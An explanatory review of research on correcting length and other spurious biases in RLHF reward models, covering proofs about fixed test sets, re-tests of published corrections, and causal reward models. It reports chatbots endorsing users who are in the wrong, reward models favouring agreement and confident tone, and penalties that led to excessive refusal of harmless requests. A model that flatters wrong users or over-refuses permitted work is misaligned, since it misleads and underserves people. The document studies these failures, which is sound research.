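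Lamparth and colleagues haven't confirmed this explanation directly. They suggest checking whether the reward model prefers confident responses to others of the same length for the same prompt. They also didn't measure whether the penalty made the models refuse more questions. A change in tone doesn't explain why a model gets more answers wrong, so the penalty may also have discouraged something the model needs to answer open questions.

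A length penalty won't necessarily make models more agreeable, even if agreeable responses tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses by eight chatbots to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for model and prompt. In the training experiment, however, the models didn't give in to objecting users significantly more often. Miao and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of penalty with other models, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal.

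### What a fixed test set can't distinguish

Most tests of a corrected reward model use a fixed set of responses to measure how often the model ranks the better response first, or how strongly its scores still correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no measure of this kind can show in general whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far, even if the true quality of every response is known.

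The proof constructs four starting chatbots that differ in how the features of their responses vary together, as the three rows of the table above do. The reward model, correction and test set are the same for all four, so every score is too. After training, the first chatbot is better and has no new bias, the second is better but has shifted on another spurious feature, the third is worse and has shifted, and the fourth is worse but has not shifted. The outcome depends on the starting chatbot, and the fixed test set contains no information about that chatbot.

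Tests that only rank responses also miss changes in reward scale. Halving every reward leaves all rankings the same but affects training as much as doubling β.

The second theorem shows that developers can tell the four outcomes apart using the trained chatbots' own outputs. They train one chatbot with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then compare the true quality of the responses and the average level of every other spurious feature. This result is less surprising than the first, because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these quantities. In practice, nobody can measure true quality perfectly or list every spurious feature, so a developer can establish at most that the bias hasn't moved to any of the features measured. Their definition of a shift also includes any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease, as in the last row of the table.

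The first theorem shows only that fixed tests can fail. Wen and colleagues trained chatbots with ten reward models and found rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, depending on the training method, between the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and how well the chatbots performed. But large failures do occur. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary reward model with InfoRM, which tries to filter out irrelevant information. The two models ranked pairs of mathematical solutions about equally well, with 67.9% and 66.1% accuracy. A chatbot trained with the ordinary reward model then solved 67.8% of the problems, while one trained with InfoRM solved only 48.0%, down from 66.9% before training.

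### Two published corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues checked whether this matters for existing methods by re-testing Huang's curve and the projection of Fein and colleagues on the same five reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked one response with the correction and one without it.

Pooled over all prompts of AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But pooling mixes in differences between prompts. For example, a request for an essay gets longer responses than a request for a date, and may also get higher or lower scores. A reward model only chooses among responses to the same prompt, so the table gives the correlation within prompts. The win rate, adjusted for length, is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge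 preferred the response picked with the correction, so 50 means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, curve | Correlation, projection | Win rate, curve | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
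| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

With the curve, all four newer models preferred shorter responses, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On mathematics problems, the curve had the opposite effect and left all five models favouring longer responses. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

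The projection did better, reducing the correlation for every model, but the AllenAI model's choices still got worse. Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both papers, so the method that did better here is their own. They also used the same curve setting for every reward model instead of tuning it for each one. Most of the win rates are close to 50%, and the re-test didn't measure confidence or agreement. The re-test shows that a correction can pass its own test and still lead to worse choices, but it doesn't show whether the bias moved to another feature.

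### Thirty methods and what they measured

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models and related preference training. None reported all the evidence that the second theorem requires. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for Huang's curve and the projection this evidence comes from the re-test. Another 12 reported better responses from a trained chatbot or from best-of-N selection, but tracked few or no other features. The remaining 13 did not clearly measure how the correction affected response quality.

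This doesn't mean that the methods failed. Several of the 12 have strong results on the outputs that matter:

- *Loose Lips* (2023) trains the reward model as a product of experts with a small model that absorbs length. Human judges preferred the resulting chatbot 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, and its responses were shorter in all six configurations.
- Chatbots trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model at the same response length. A later reimplementation on other data found no advantage, although it didn't compare responses of equal length.
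- FiMi-RM (2026), which models a curved relation between length and reward, raised the length-adjusted win rate and shortened responses in all seven settings tested.
- Crome raised the length-adjusted win rate of a trained chatbot from 52.4% to 59.9% in a later version of the paper.

Crome also comes closest to providing the evidence that Lamparth and colleagues ask for. It measured the trained chatbot's response length, which fell slightly, and the rate of refusals of harmless requests under best-of-N selection, which rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points. It didn't measure confidence or agreement with the user in those responses. None of the 30 works measured the confidence of a chatbot's outputs, although it is one of the features a length correction is most likely to affect.

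An improvement in overall quality can also matter more than a shift in some other feature. For example, much better answers from a chatbot may be worth a slightly more confident tone. But the quality measure may fail to detect damage caused by the shift, as multiple-choice accuracy did in the length-penalty experiment.

### Causal reward models from 2026

Two recent methods, neither among the 30, are meant to handle unnamed spurious features. CausalRM, by Yang and colleagues, splits the reward model's internal vector into two parts and computes the reward only from the first. A second output layer predicts people's preferences from the other part, and training changes the network so that these predictions fail. A third component must reconstruct the original vector from both parts, which stops the network from discarding information altogether.

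This training keeps useful information out of the second part, but it doesn't clearly keep length out of the first. If length predicts people's preferences, including it helps the first part predict them. Even so, a chatbot trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary reward model and 72.5% for the best alternative. In dialogue, a language model judged the CausalRM chatbot's responses better than those of the ordinarily trained chatbot in 54.8% of comparisons and worse in 12.1%.

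Yang and colleagues checked for length and agreement biases in the reward model, but not in the chatbot's responses. CausalRM's average score hardly varied with the length of a solution. To test for agreement bias, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" mostly to preferred training responses. On test pairs where the phrase appeared at random, training on this data instead of clean data lowered CausalRM's accuracy by 1.7 points and the ordinary model's by 11.4 points. This test used an agreeable opening phrase, which is a much simpler feature than siding with a user who is wrong.

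The other method, CARP, rests on the idea that a good response reveals what the question was. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train a decoder to reconstruct the vector of a prompt from a response. They use four responses per prompt, so that the decoder learns what the responses share and not the style of any one of them. The reconstruction error s then enters the training of the reward model:

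P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_A − r_B) + k × (s_A − s_B))

After training, they use r alone. As in a product of experts, r learns to offset the added term, so a response that contains little information about its prompt loses reward.

CARP raised the accuracy of a nine-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. In best-of-8 selection, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the average response shrank from 1,667 to 1,611 characters. Lu and colleagues also had a language model lengthen and then shorten the same responses. The ordinary reward model scored the longer version higher in only 24.6% of cases, compared with 48.0% for CARP, so length had little effect on CARP's scores. Accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, because a refusal contains little about the request and so looks off-topic. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with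 CARP or measure confidence.

Fein and colleagues measured the widest range of biases, including confidence, agreement, the order of answer options and similarity to a particular language model's style. They too worked with reward models and best-of-N selection, not with trained chatbots. Their projection made reward models penalize hedged answers less and barely changed average accuracy on a general benchmark, but it didn't fix the bias toward agreeing with the user. Whenever it weakened a reward model's preference for agreeing with a user who was wrong, it also weakened the preference for agreeing with one who was right, or had other drawbacks. Agreement is often a sign of a good answer, and the reward models seem to represent useful and harmful agreement along the same direction.
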